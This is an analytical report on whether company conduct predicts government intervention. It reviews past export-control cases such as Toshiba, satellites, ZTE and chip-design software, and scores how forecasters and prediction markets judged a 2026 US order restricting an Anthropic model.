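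Competitors quickly exploited those worries. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and promised access without borders. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call these announcements responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising, but Z.ai must have been working on GLM-5.2 well before 12 June.

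## Earlier controls and company conduct: satellites, Toshiba, ZTE and chip-design software

Limits on key length and computer speed applied to every exporter alike, so they cannot show whether a company's behaviour affects how officials treat it. The US government has also acted after particular companies broke export rules, or after officials suspected them of doing so. Past conduct is most likely to predict intervention in those cases.

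### Toshiba Machine and the Soviet propellers

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the electronic controls. The sales broke the rules of COCOM, through which the United States and its allies limited exports to the Soviet bloc. According to King's College London, both companies obtained their governments' permission by misdescribing the equipment.

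When the sales came to light, they set off a serious dispute between the United States and Japan. Accounts differ on how they were discovered. In one, an employee of the trading company involved tried to blackmail his colleagues and eventually contacted COCOM in Paris. In the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and uncovered the sales by combining this with other evidence.

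No one would have predicted any of this from Toshiba Machine's public record. The National Academies describe Japan's export controls as a system built on trust that had worked without major controversy for over three decades. Six months after Toshiba's admission, anonymous congressional sources described secret intelligence reports of other sales. The Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges* mentions a chip factory of questionable legality for Czechoslovakia in 1979 and a clearly illegal assembly line for East Germany in 1986. If those reports are accurate, Toshiba's record was worse than it looked, but an outsider making a forecast in 1986 could not have known that.

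Congress punished only the Toshiba and Kongsberg companies, although others faced similar allegations. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that a Norwegian investigation named French, West German and Italian firms suspected of sending milling equipment to the Soviet bloc. The evidence against those firms may have been weaker, and the Pentagon said that undoing the damage from the propeller machines would cost at least $1 billion. Toshiba was also a more attractive target than a French toolmaker because it was a household name in America and Congress was angry about the trade deficit with Japan.

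The Reagan administration opposed the sanctions. According to a document in the Reagan Library (1987), it thought the real problem was weak national control systems, which allied governments would have to fix. Congress still imposed a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba Machine in the trade act of 1988. The executive order implementing the act, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also stopped federal agencies from buying from the parent companies, Toshiba Corporation and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, for three years. In Japan, a court had fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and given suspended sentences, and the government had barred the company from exporting to the Eastern bloc for a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*.

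Even the American sanctions had large gaps. Congress exempted goods under contracts signed before 30 June 1987, and TariffLens' *Toshiba-Kongsberg Sanctions; Contract or Binding Agreement Exception* records an importer asking customs officials whether its injection moulding machines qualified. The sanctions began in December 1988, more than four years after the last machines sold to the Soviet Union had arrived, so they could deter other companies but could not reverse the quieting of the submarines.

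### Two satellite makers and a control on the whole industry

In the 1990s American companies often launched communications satellites on China's Long March rockets. Rockets carrying Hughes satellites exploded in 1992 and 1995, and one carrying a Loral satellite crashed in 1996. Employees of both companies helped the Chinese work out what had gone wrong. Advice that makes a commercial rocket more reliable can also improve a ballistic missile. The House Select Committee chaired by Christopher Cox, known as the Cox Committee, investigated and charged that the companies had given China banned information, as the Los Angeles Times' *The System Takes Heat for Possible Transfer of Secrets* recounts.

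The government was relaxing its satellite controls at the time. *Senate Hearing 105-850* describes how President Clinton moved control of the commercial satellites still on the Munitions List to the Commerce Department in 1996. Hughes had already given its advice on both failed launches by then, so its conduct alone had not led to stricter rules.

In April 1998, The New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. The Senate Intelligence Committee says its own inquiry began with this report. It also notes that the president had approved another Loral launch that February, although Justice Department officials feared that approval could affect the criminal investigation. The story was also politically damaging because Loral's chief executive was a major donor to the president's party.

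Congress responded by putting every commercial satellite back on the Munitions List from 15 March 1999. It passed the law in October 1998, before the Cox Committee had approved its report and before the government had penalised either company for helping China. Congressional Research Service's *China* lists the later settlements of $13 million from Lockheed Martin in 2000, $20 million from Loral in 2002, and $32 million from Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, in 2003. A manufacturer that had never worked with China now needed a State Department licence to sell a satellite to Canada, a change it could not have predicted from its own record or avoided with a better one.

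It is hard to judge from public evidence whether the advice helped China's missile programme. The Congressional Research Service refers to at least three classified studies that reportedly found harm to national security. It also notes that China reported 28 consecutive successful launches after the 1996 failure. That record fits the allegation, but engineers usually try to improve their rockets after losing three, with or without foreign help.

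Estimates of what the control cost the industry vary widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put the American share of world satellite exports at 73% in 1995 and 25% in 2005. Critics often quote a fall in the American market share from 83% in 1999 to 50% in 2008. These figures must measure different things, since otherwise the American share would have doubled between 2005 and 2008 with the control still in force. The trade group's comparison also starts four years before the control did, and demand for communications satellites slumped after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s. The control probably did cost American suppliers some sales, because a European manufacturer began offering satellites free of controlled American parts, much as Sakana later advertised a model free of export controls.

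In January 2013 Congress again allowed the president to loosen the rules, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. By then the control had lasted more than 15 years, far longer than the investigations into the companies whose conduct prompted it.

### ZTE's broken settlement

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, is the strongest evidence here that a company's conduct predicts government intervention. In March 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $1.19 billion after illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea and misleading investigators, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018). The settlement included a seven-year denial of export privileges, which would cut ZTE off from American goods, but the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it on condition that ZTE kept to the agreement.

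A year later ZTE admitted that it had not kept to the agreement. According to a later Bureau order, the company told the Bureau on 6 March 2018 that it had made false statements in two letters about disciplining 39 employees involved in the original violations. ZTE had not cut some of their bonuses or reprimanded them when it should have. On 15 April the Bureau activated the denial.

In its defence, ZTE (2018) said it had spent over $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and provided more than 132,000 pages of documents. The Bureau was more interested in whether particular statements were true than in the spending and paperwork, which made ZTE appear to be reforming quickly.

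ZTE relied on American chips and software, and within a month it said its main operations had stopped. On 13 May President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get the company back into business, adding, "Too many jobs in China lost." In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by the United States. The Bureau lifted the denial on 13 July, 89 days into its seven-year term.

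In early 2018, ZTE's guilty plea and suspended order were good reasons to think it far more likely than other telecoms companies to lose access to American goods. They were a poor guide to how long a ban would last. ZTE had lied about complying with a settlement that covered earlier lies, which would ordinarily have left it little hope of leniency, but the president was willing to end the ban early because he wanted concessions from China.

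### Chip-design software in the 2025 trade talks

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for electronic design automation software, which engineers use to design modern chips. In May 2025 the Bureau sent each company an is-informed letter restricting sales to China. Cadence's letter, dated 23 May, required a licence for software and technology in two control-list categories whenever a party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere. The Bureau saw an unacceptable risk that the products would reach a military end use, according to Cadence's filing as quoted by TipRanks.

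Such letters usually concern particular buyers, as when the Bureau wrote to the equipment maker Applied Materials in 2020 about one Chinese chipmaker, SMIC. But these letters treated China as a whole as a diversion risk, as Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was broader still.

Under the chip-design letters, Chinese customers could still use software already installed on their own machines, but they could not get updates or patches. Synopsys stopped all sales in China while it worked out what its letter meant, according to an internal memo described by Tech Monitor. It suspended its financial forecasts on the day the letter arrived (Synopsys, 2025).

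The companies' conduct does not explain the timing of the restrictions. Within the same few days, American officials also restricted exports of ethane, butane, machine tools and aviation equipment, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025), and an ethane exporter's compliance record had no obvious connection to China's military. The United States and China were then accusing each other of breaking a trade truce. In late June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the American measures "countermeasures" and said they would end once China resumed deliveries of rare earths, Fortune (2025) reported. On 2 July Synopsys learned that the restrictions had been lifted. The Bureau also withdrew its letters to Cadence and Siemens, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Kirkland & Ellis had suggested in June that a détente might lead the United States to lift the restrictions.

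Cadence was the one recipient about to admit to serious violations, which makes the case especially useful. Between 2015 and 2020 its Chinese subsidiary supplied about $45 million of hardware, software and chip designs to a military university that the United States had blacklisted for its work on supercomputers. The sales went through an alias, CSCC. The Bureau's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* quotes an employee's email telling colleagues, "Be careful we call CSCC", because the subject was too sensitive. The customer database listed a nonexistent address that closely resembled one on the university's campus.

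Cadence's American lawyers put sales to the alias on hold in September 2020. On 28 July 2025, less than four weeks after withdrawing the letters it sent in May, the Bureau (2025) announced a $95 million penalty. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty to a criminal charge, and Paul Weiss puts its total payment at $140 million. A case of this size takes much longer than two months to prepare, so the Bureau must already have known a good deal about the violations when it sent the letters.

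Nothing suggests that this knowledge affected the letters. Hemmelgarn (2025) writes in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* that Siemens also received a letter dated 23 May, covering the same two categories as Cadence's. Synopsys received its letter six days later, and its memo describes a similar scope. The Bureau treated Cadence like its competitors in the trade dispute and punished the company's conduct in a separate case, under separate rules.

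### How self-disclosure affects penalties

A company that discovers it has broken export rules can report itself to the Bureau, which calls this a voluntary self-disclosure. Under the Bureau's guidelines, the starting penalty depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether officials consider it egregious, meaning especially serious. For a company that illegally exported $10 million of goods in one shipment, the starting penalty would be as follows:

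| Type of violation | Company disclosed it | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

Officials then adjust the amount for other factors, including the quality of the company's compliance programme and its cooperation. The highest figure, twice the value of the transaction, is also the legal maximum for a shipment of that size.

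The Bureau revised the guidelines in September 2024 to encourage disclosure (the Bureau's *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines*, 2024). The new version counts a failure to disclose against a company, creates a separate track for minor violations and removes earlier caps on penalties, according to Alston & Bird's *BIS Powers Up Its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines*. It also ends a credit for spending on compliance (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified*). A company that discloses a violation still gives up the chance that it would have gone undetected. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) advises that the decision to disclose still depends heavily on the facts.

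Two settlements from 2026 show how much the result can vary. In February Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million for sending chip-making equipment worth about $126 million to SMIC. The Bureau's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* credits the company with a compliance programme tailored to its risks and more than 1,100 licence applications. The Bureau's letter about SMIC arrived on 25 September 2020, and the next day a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on a plan to finish the equipment in South Korea. Applied's trade specialists thought that enough work there would make the machines Korean, but that idea comes from customs law and is not in the export regulations. The company paid the maximum penalty. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) describes the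 case as evidence of a continued focus on how goods are routed.

Bosch, the German engineering company, had a much thinner compliance operation. According to the Bureau's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), it had over 400,000 employees, but for most of the period only one person in its American export team worked mainly on US export controls. In August 2020 a German colleague confused two rules and told a subsidiary that it could keep selling sensors to Huawei, the blacklisted Chinese telecoms company. Suppliers repeatedly warned the subsidiary that it could not, but it continued the sales for four years. When one supplier was cautious, the subsidiary decided not to use that supplier.

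Bosch then reported itself and cooperated. It paid $36.2 million on exports worth $72.4 million. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute, citing the disclosure, the cooperation, the size of the Bureau's penalty and the 66 people Bosch had added to its compliance staff. Holland & Knight (2026) still considers the amount significant for mistakes that were not wilful.

| Company | Value of exports | Disclosed by the company? | Bureau's penalty | Penalty as share of value |
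|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | $17.1 million | Yes | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Bosch, 2026 | $72.4 million | Yes | $36.2 million | 50% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126.3 million | Not mentioned in the Bureau's announcement | $252.5 million | 200% |
| Cadence, 2025 | $45.3 million | Not mentioned in the Bureau's announcement | $95 million | 210% |

At Applied's rate, Bosch would have paid about $145 million, four times what it did pay. The guidelines can account for this gap exactly, because disclosure halves the starting amount and treating a violation as ordinary rather than egregious halves it again. Cadence's share is above 200% because its penalty also covered later violations whose value is not included in the $45.3 million.

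The comparison does not isolate the effect of disclosure, because the violations also differed. Bosch sold sensors of a kind found in phones and cars because it misunderstood a rule, while Applied redesigned its production for a single restricted customer after a direct warning. Officials might have treated Applied more harshly than Bosch even if it had reported itself. Penalties can also vary widely among companies that disclose. The Bureau (2024) fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which had reported itself, only $500,000 for 74 shipments to a blacklisted Chinese firm.

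Even so, an exporter can estimate what it will save by reporting a violation, much as a factory can under the environmental regulators' leniency policy. But self-reporting would not have prevented the May letter to Cadence.

### Punishing violations and preventing harm

| Case | Trigger | Prior record | Scope | Duration | Reason for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | Exposure of its Soviet sales in 1987 | No publicly known violations | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg companies, with narrower limits on their parents | Three years from December 1988 | The law set a time limit |
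| Satellites | Press reports in 1998 about help to China | Hughes and Loral under investigation, but not yet penalised for it | Every American maker of commercial satellites | March 1999 to November 2014 for most satellites | Industry pressure and a change of law |
| ZTE | False statements about discipline | Guilty plea in 2017 | One company | 89 days | Presidential intervention and a new settlement |
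| Chip-design software | Trade dispute with China | Cadence under investigation | Three companies' sales to China | 34 to 40 days | Trade agreement |

Conduct must predict punishment to some extent, because officials cannot lawfully fine a company that has done nothing wrong. The companies' earlier records are a more informative test. ZTE's record would have singled it out, but Toshiba Machine's public record would not have, and Applied Materials, with its compliance programme and long history of licence applications, would have looked safer than most exporters. A company's earlier record therefore seems to be only a moderate guide to punishment. Its response once it learns of a violation is more useful, at least for estimating the size of a fine.

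A company's conduct is a weaker predictor of preventive controls. The chip-design letters imposed the same restrictions on a company with a pending criminal case as on its competitors. The satellite control was prompted by the conduct of two companies, but it applied to all their competitors too. Ranking satellite makers by their compliance records in 1997 would have helped a forecaster slightly in predicting who might be fined, but not in predicting who would need a State Department licence.

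The Bureau sent Applied Materials a letter in 2020 because of concerns about SMIC, though Applied had done nothing to provoke it. The company was later penalized for what it did after the letter arrived. Anthropic, by contrast, obeyed its letter within hours, and the president soon praised the company. A good reputation may not prevent such a letter, but the recipient still has considerable influence over what happens next.

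The June order was preventive in legal form, since Commerce did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any export rule, but officials justified it partly by the company's conduct. The distinction matters because punishment normally comes with more process. The Bureau gave ZTE, which had lied to it, formal notice and a chance to respond before cutting the company off, whereas Anthropic got only phone calls on the day of the order. Officials can argue that prevention has to be quick. But a government that can act without proving a violation can also use a preventive order to punish a company whose conduct it merely dislikes, and it need not say in the letter which it is doing.

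## What forecasters predicted in 2026 and how they scored

Probabilities that forecasters published before the June order are a fairer test of how foreseeable it was than explanations given afterward, because almost any explanation looks convincing once people know which company the government restricted. Some of these forecasts come from Metaculus, which combines its users' estimates. Others come from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance. Manifold works much the same way with play money.

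Before 12 June 2026, nobody appears to have published a probability that the US government would stop a model already on sale. The closest forecasts concerned new laws, formal powers or government takeovers.

### What people asked before June

Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) concerned a veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. The estimate was 10% when the question opened in June 2025 and still 10% that October, when Metaculus also showed a 25% chance of federally mandated safety checks by January 2029. On an earlier question, Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?*, only 13 forecasters took part. They gave an 89% chance to restrictions on at least some recipients but 10% to restrictions covering 100 or more countries, whereas the June letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

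The odds of formal regulation seemed higher in May 2026, when the White House was considering government review of new models. X-Risk Daily (2026), an automated news digest, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 32% chance that the government would regulate the release of all new frontier models by 3 November. Octagon AI, a service that compares market prices with its own estimates, recorded an 18% price for Trump ordering pre-release review before 1 June. Neither happened, since the executive order of 2 June and the September accord both left review voluntary.

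Other forecasters considered more drastic possibilities. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* stood at 14% in April, though only four people had traded. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a 2025 workshop where six professional forecasters and five policy experts gave a median probability of 34% that a government-led project would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold.

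Even perfect answers to these questions would have given little warning of the June order. The government stopped Fable 5 without a new law, a formal veto or a takeover, so the Metaculus veto question could still resolve "no".

### FutureSearch's four causes

The most detailed forecast came six days after the order, from FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasting software. A forecaster there used the software to answer dozens of linked questions, then adjusted the answers by hand where they contradicted one another. FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) includes the forecast, its revisions, and the company's own score.

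Nobody outside the government knew why officials had acted, so the forecaster listed four possible causes and gave each a probability. The next step was to assume each cause in turn and forecast what would follow from it. These were the main numbers on 23 June:

| Assumed cause | Probability of cause | Median return for US users | Chance of a compromise | Chance that Fable 5 returns weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
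| Political leverage | 52% | 9 July | 49% | 22% |
| Worry about foreign access | 30% | 9 July | 54% | 21% |
| Sincere mistake | 10% | 3 July | 45% | 14% |
| Dangerous capability | 8% | 18 September | 49% | 58% |

Dangerous capability ranked last as an explanation for the ban because barring only foreigners makes little sense if the model would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Concern about foreign access explains the ban better, but officials refused to exempt even close allies, and FutureSearch estimated only a 21% chance that a China-linked group had gained meaningful access to Mythos.

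Political leverage came first, partly because officials had restricted only Anthropic and Lutnick had reportedly told Amodei that taking the models offline was the point. That remark is weaker evidence than it seems, because an official who sincerely thought the flaw was dangerous would also have wanted the models offline.

To get an overall forecast, FutureSearch multiplied the chance of an outcome under each cause by the probability of that cause, then added the results. For a compromise, the sum is:

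0.52 × 49% + 0.30 × 54% + 0.10 × 45% + 0.08 × 49% = 25.5% + 16.2% + 4.5% + 3.9% = 50.1%

The other half was split between a quick return with few concessions (27%), a stalemate into 2027 (12%) and a settlement that mostly favoured the government (11%).

The median dates cannot be averaged in this way, so FutureSearch combined the full range of dates under each cause and got a median of about 10 July. A separate forecast that was not split by cause gave 2 July. FutureSearch gave the first method more weight and settled on 9 July.

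### How the forecast scored

FutureSearch's first published median for Fable 5's return was 12 July. FutureSearch moved it to 7 July after Trump's friendlier interview, then to 9 July because no deal had followed and because of Senator Warner's remark about Mythos and classified systems. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so the three forecasts were 11, 6 and 8 days late, and the last revision made the forecast worse. When FutureSearch made that revision on 23 June, it expected a further wait of 16 days, twice as long as the actual one.

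FutureSearch judges that it did well on three of its four main predictions: the date, the continued limits on Mythos and the compromise. That is a little generous. Mythos 5 did return only to about 100 vetted organisations, but this happened on 26 June, before Fable 5 came back. FutureSearch had expected it around December, well after Fable 5.

The compromise also only partly matched the one FutureSearch had described, which included nationality checks and continued limits on foreigners. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, the terms Anthropic accepted included neither.

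FutureSearch does not score its forecast that Fable 5 would probably return at full strength. Its numbers imply about a 24% chance of a weakened model. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks harmless coding requests more often, but users may reasonably disagree about whether that is a material change.

FutureSearch's clear miss was its forecast for foreign customers. It gave them about a 5% chance of regaining access by 1 July and expected them to wait until spring 2027. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored access globally.

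The reasoning behind the wrong forecast was sensible. The letter barred only foreigners, so Anthropic could in principle readmit Americans by checking nationality, while foreigners had to wait for Commerce to lift the order. But Anthropic's new identity-verification policy would not take effect until about 8 July, and Commerce lifted the whole order before then.

FutureSearch was reassured because its software put foreign customers last under all four causes. That agreement was weak evidence, since the software used the same news reports each time and could easily repeat a mistake.

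### What the markets expected

Traders were much more optimistic at first. On 15 June, CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) showed Polymarket at 78.5% for a return by 1 July and 59.5% for one by 22 June. At about the same time, *Prediction market traders speculate Anthropic will restore access quickly to AI model*, a repost of a CNBC story, showed Kalshi at 58% for a return before July and 74% for one by 10 July. These prices were for a return to American customers. Under the Polymarket rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026), a return that excluded foreigners would also have counted.

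By 23 June Polymarket had fallen to about 34% for 1 July. Two days later both markets were at about 30%, almost the same as FutureSearch's 29%. FutureSearch presents this as the markets converging on its forecast, but the fall turned out to make them less accurate.

A Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. For a return by 1 July, which happened, Polymarket's early price scores (1 − 0.785)², or 0.05, and FutureSearch's 29% scores 0.50. But Polymarket's price at the same moment for a return by 22 June scores 0.35, because that date passed without a return. The early traders may simply have been optimistic about every date.

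A single day also made a large difference to who was right. Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket, gives a price of 41% on 24 June in *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026). That contract lost because Fable 5 returned a day after the deadline. On 1 July, Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* showed 99%, up 74.9 points in 24 hours. So the day before, traders had put the chance of a return by 3 July at only about 24%, although Axios had already reported that Fable 5 was on track to come back.

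### A simulation of the supply-chain dispute

In March a forecaster in a Metaculus tournament had used a different method to predict whether Anthropic, in its earlier dispute with the Pentagon, would still be designated a supply-chain risk on 1 May. The forecaster divided the legal fight into steps, estimated the chance of each and simulated the sequence 200,000 times.

The estimates drew on lawsuits by companies that the Pentagon had listed as linked to China's military. The phone maker Xiaomi won a preliminary injunction 39 days after suing, and the mapping company Luokung won one after 62 days. The Pentagon then withdrew Xiaomi's listing and did not list Luokung again. The drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai did not ask for an injunction, and both lost after about 18 months. Xiaomi and Luokung seemed the better comparisons because Anthropic had also asked for an injunction, but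 two Chinese companies challenging a different law are weak evidence for a forecast.

The main difficulty was that Anthropic faced two designations in two courts. The forecaster gave an 83% chance that Judge Lin in California would rule for Anthropic, but only a 45% chance that her order would cover both designations. Multiplying these gives a 37% chance that her ruling alone would clear the company. Otherwise, Anthropic would also need relief from the D.C. Circuit, which the forecaster thought 70% likely, or the government would have to back down.

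The simulation gave a 43% chance that a designation would still be in force on 1 May, while the Metaculus crowd gave 50%. The simulation's estimate had risen from 14% to 43% after the correction of one legal mistake, the assumption that either court could remove both designations. Traders may also have underestimated how hard it would be to remove both, since Astral Codex Ten cites a market price from early March that gave the designation only a 28% chance of surviving.

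Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic 17 days after it sued, faster than the courts had acted for Xiaomi or Luokung. The answer for 1 May was therefore yes, which the crowd had thought slightly more likely than the simulation did. The simulation's most likely route to a yes, at about 13%, was a narrow win in California that left the second designation standing. This is close to what happened, as Judge Lin's order left the second designation in place and the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation in September.

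The Xiaomi and Luokung cases were therefore a good guide to only one of the two courts. The forecaster also gave a 91% chance that federal agencies would still be avoiding Anthropic in practice on 1 May even if the courts had lifted the designation. That looks too high, because the NSA and NASA had reportedly begun deploying Mythos by April.

### Why the ending was easier to forecast than the target

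By 18 June FutureSearch knew which company, which models and which legal instrument were involved. Both sides had reasons to settle, the dispute could end in only a few ways, and news arrived every day. A forecaster in May would have needed to foresee Amazon's finding, its chief executive's report to the government and Amodei's response. That forecaster might have guessed that Anthropic was the most likely target, given its history with the Pentagon, but not that it would lose a public model in June.

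Forecasts about which developer will be next are hard to score because the probability for each one is low. In late June, FutureSearch (2026) gave a 12% chance that another frontier developer would receive a comparable order by the end of 2026, rising to 30% by the end of 2027. It named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as possible targets. If the five were equally likely, each had about a 2.4% chance in 2026. If no order comes, a forecaster who gave OpenAI 1% and another who gave it 10% will both look right.

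Traders gave further intervention higher odds than FutureSearch did. On 17 June Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026) stood at 52%, although its rules would have counted even a ban on serving one country. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* was at 40%, with only five traders. On 4 July Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* (2026) showed a Polymarket price of 44%. No such order had become public by early December, so FutureSearch's lower forecast looks better so far.

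FutureSearch expected other developers to avoid orders because they cooperated with the government. Within days of the forecast's last revision, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at officials' request. The government did not need to issue an order, but OpenAI cooperated partly by accepting the restriction. On 17 June, Manifold had put only a 20% chance on an OpenAI model undergoing something comparable to Anthropic's withdrawal that year.

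### Why a good forecast does not confirm the cause

FutureSearch thought politics was the most likely cause, at 52%, and a compromise the most likely ending, at 50.1%. The dispute did end in a compromise, but that is almost no evidence about whether politics was the cause, because FutureSearch gave a compromise at least a 45% chance under every cause. The political explanation contributed 25.5 of the 50.1 percentage points, so the compromise should move its probability from 52% to 25.5 ÷ 50.1, or about 51%.

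An outcome can distinguish between causes only if it was much likelier under one than another. In FutureSearch's forecasts, a weakened model best meets that condition. If the new classifier counts as weakening Fable 5, the same calculation raises the probability that dangerous capability was the cause from 8% to about 20%, although politics remains the most likely cause at 48%. The model's quick return is evidence against dangerous capability, since FutureSearch expected the longest wait if the capability itself was dangerous.

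How officials treat other companies may be better evidence of their motives than the end of this dispute. In late June, Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026) also treated the limits on GPT-5.6 as evidence of genuine security concerns about Fable 5. FutureSearch made its 52% forecast before those limits became public and would have had good reason to lower it afterwards.

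## Why the claim is hard to test, and what a fair test needs

FutureSearch forecast the end of one dispute after its target was known. The claim that a developer's safety record predicts government intervention is much broader, because it covers every developer and every release. By early December 2026, the public record contained one American order that took a frontier model off the market and one request that delayed another model. With so few events, it is hard to confirm a correct theory or rule out a wrong one.

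### How often a useless predictor succeeds

Suppose the government restricts one of six frontier model developers. A predictor ranks the six and succeeds if the restricted one comes first. A predictor unrelated to officials' decisions still has a 1 in 6 chance of succeeding. Alphabetical order, for example, passes this test for June 2026, because Anthropic comes before Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

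Counting releases instead of developers makes a correct prediction look more impressive. If the six developers made 30 releases and officials restricted one, a useless predictor would pick it out 1 time in 30, or 3.3%, which is below the 5% limit many scientists use for significance. But this holds only if someone chose the predictor before the event. If people try ten independent useless predictors afterwards, the chance that at least one fits by luck is 1 − (29/30)^10, or about 29%. With six developers instead of 30 releases, it is 84%. Commentators on the June order could easily find ten. Even without considering the model itself, they could choose from the launch, the share sale, the lawsuit, Amodei's essays and Amazon's rivalry.

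A record with no interventions is also weak evidence. If each release had a 10% chance of intervention, a run of 30 releases without one would still happen about 4% of the time (0.9^30). By the usual 95% standard, such a run therefore rules out only rates above roughly 10%. Dividing three by the number of releases gives this limit approximately. One intervention in 30 releases is compatible with any true rate from about 0.1% to 17%, so a developer could not tell from it whether intervention is a freak accident or a routine part of doing business.

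### When every explanation points to the same company

In June 2026 Anthropic had the highest safety grade, probably the model with the strongest cyber abilities, and an upcoming share sale. Ranking developers by any of these would have put Anthropic first. The export-control order therefore supports all three predictors equally, and further study of which developer came first cannot distinguish between them.

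Only a developer that ranks high on one predictor and low on another can help separate their effects. OpenAI is not much help because, like Anthropic, it had a high safety grade (the second-highest), a model of similar ability and, by late August, plans to sell shares. It differed from Anthropic mainly in its relations with the government. Comparing the two can therefore reveal something about politics, but very little about whether safety documentation matters after accounting for capability.

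### Updating on two cases

Bayes' rule shows how much a case should change someone's mind. One multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before the case by the probability of the outcome if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Two hypotheses could explain the June order. On the capability hypothesis, officials restrain any new model with dangerous cyber abilities. On the grudge hypothesis, they act because of their quarrels with Anthropic. Suppose each hypothesis starts at 50%, and the order had a 20% chance under each. Then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for both, so both remain at 50%. The result would be the same if the chance were 2% under both, or 90% under both.

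GPT-5.6 is more informative, because the hypotheses lead to different expectations about OpenAI:

| What officials do about GPT-5.6 | Chance under capability | Chance under grudge |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a binding order | 40% | 5% |
| Request a limited release | 40% | 15% |
| Nothing | 20% | 80% |

Officials made a request, which raises the probability of the capability hypothesis from 50% to about 73%. The products for the two hypotheses are 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, and 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.075) ≈ 0.73.

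The answer depends a lot on how one records the outcome. A researcher who counts any limit on deployment as an intervention would compare 80% with 20%, raising the probability of the capability hypothesis to 80%. One who counts only binding orders would find none, compare 60% with 95%, and lower it to 39%. The press accounts would support several choices. CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) describes a White House request. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, writes that the Commerce Department "cleared" the wide release, which sounds more like a licence. Anyone who decides what counts as an intervention after reading the news can therefore get the result they prefer.

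The cases were also not independent. Officials with a grudge might have limited GPT-5.6 to make their treatment of Anthropic look consistent. If this motive raises the chance of a request under the grudge hypothesis from 15% to 30%, the probability of the capability hypothesis reaches only 57%.

Suppose instead that the alternative to the capability hypothesis is a documentation hypothesis, under which officials act against the developers that describe their models' dangers most thoroughly. OpenAI also ranks near the top on documentation, so the request is about equally likely under either hypothesis. Both stay at 50%, and the second case is almost as useless as the first for judging the effect of documentation.

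### Interventions that nobody hears about

The public list of interventions is certainly incomplete. The government does not publish is-informed letters, as Just Security points out. The public learned of the one to Anthropic because the company announced it the same evening, and Bloomberg published the text four days later. Outsiders learned from a memo to staff that officials were approving OpenAI's customers one by one. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays the memo from The Information.

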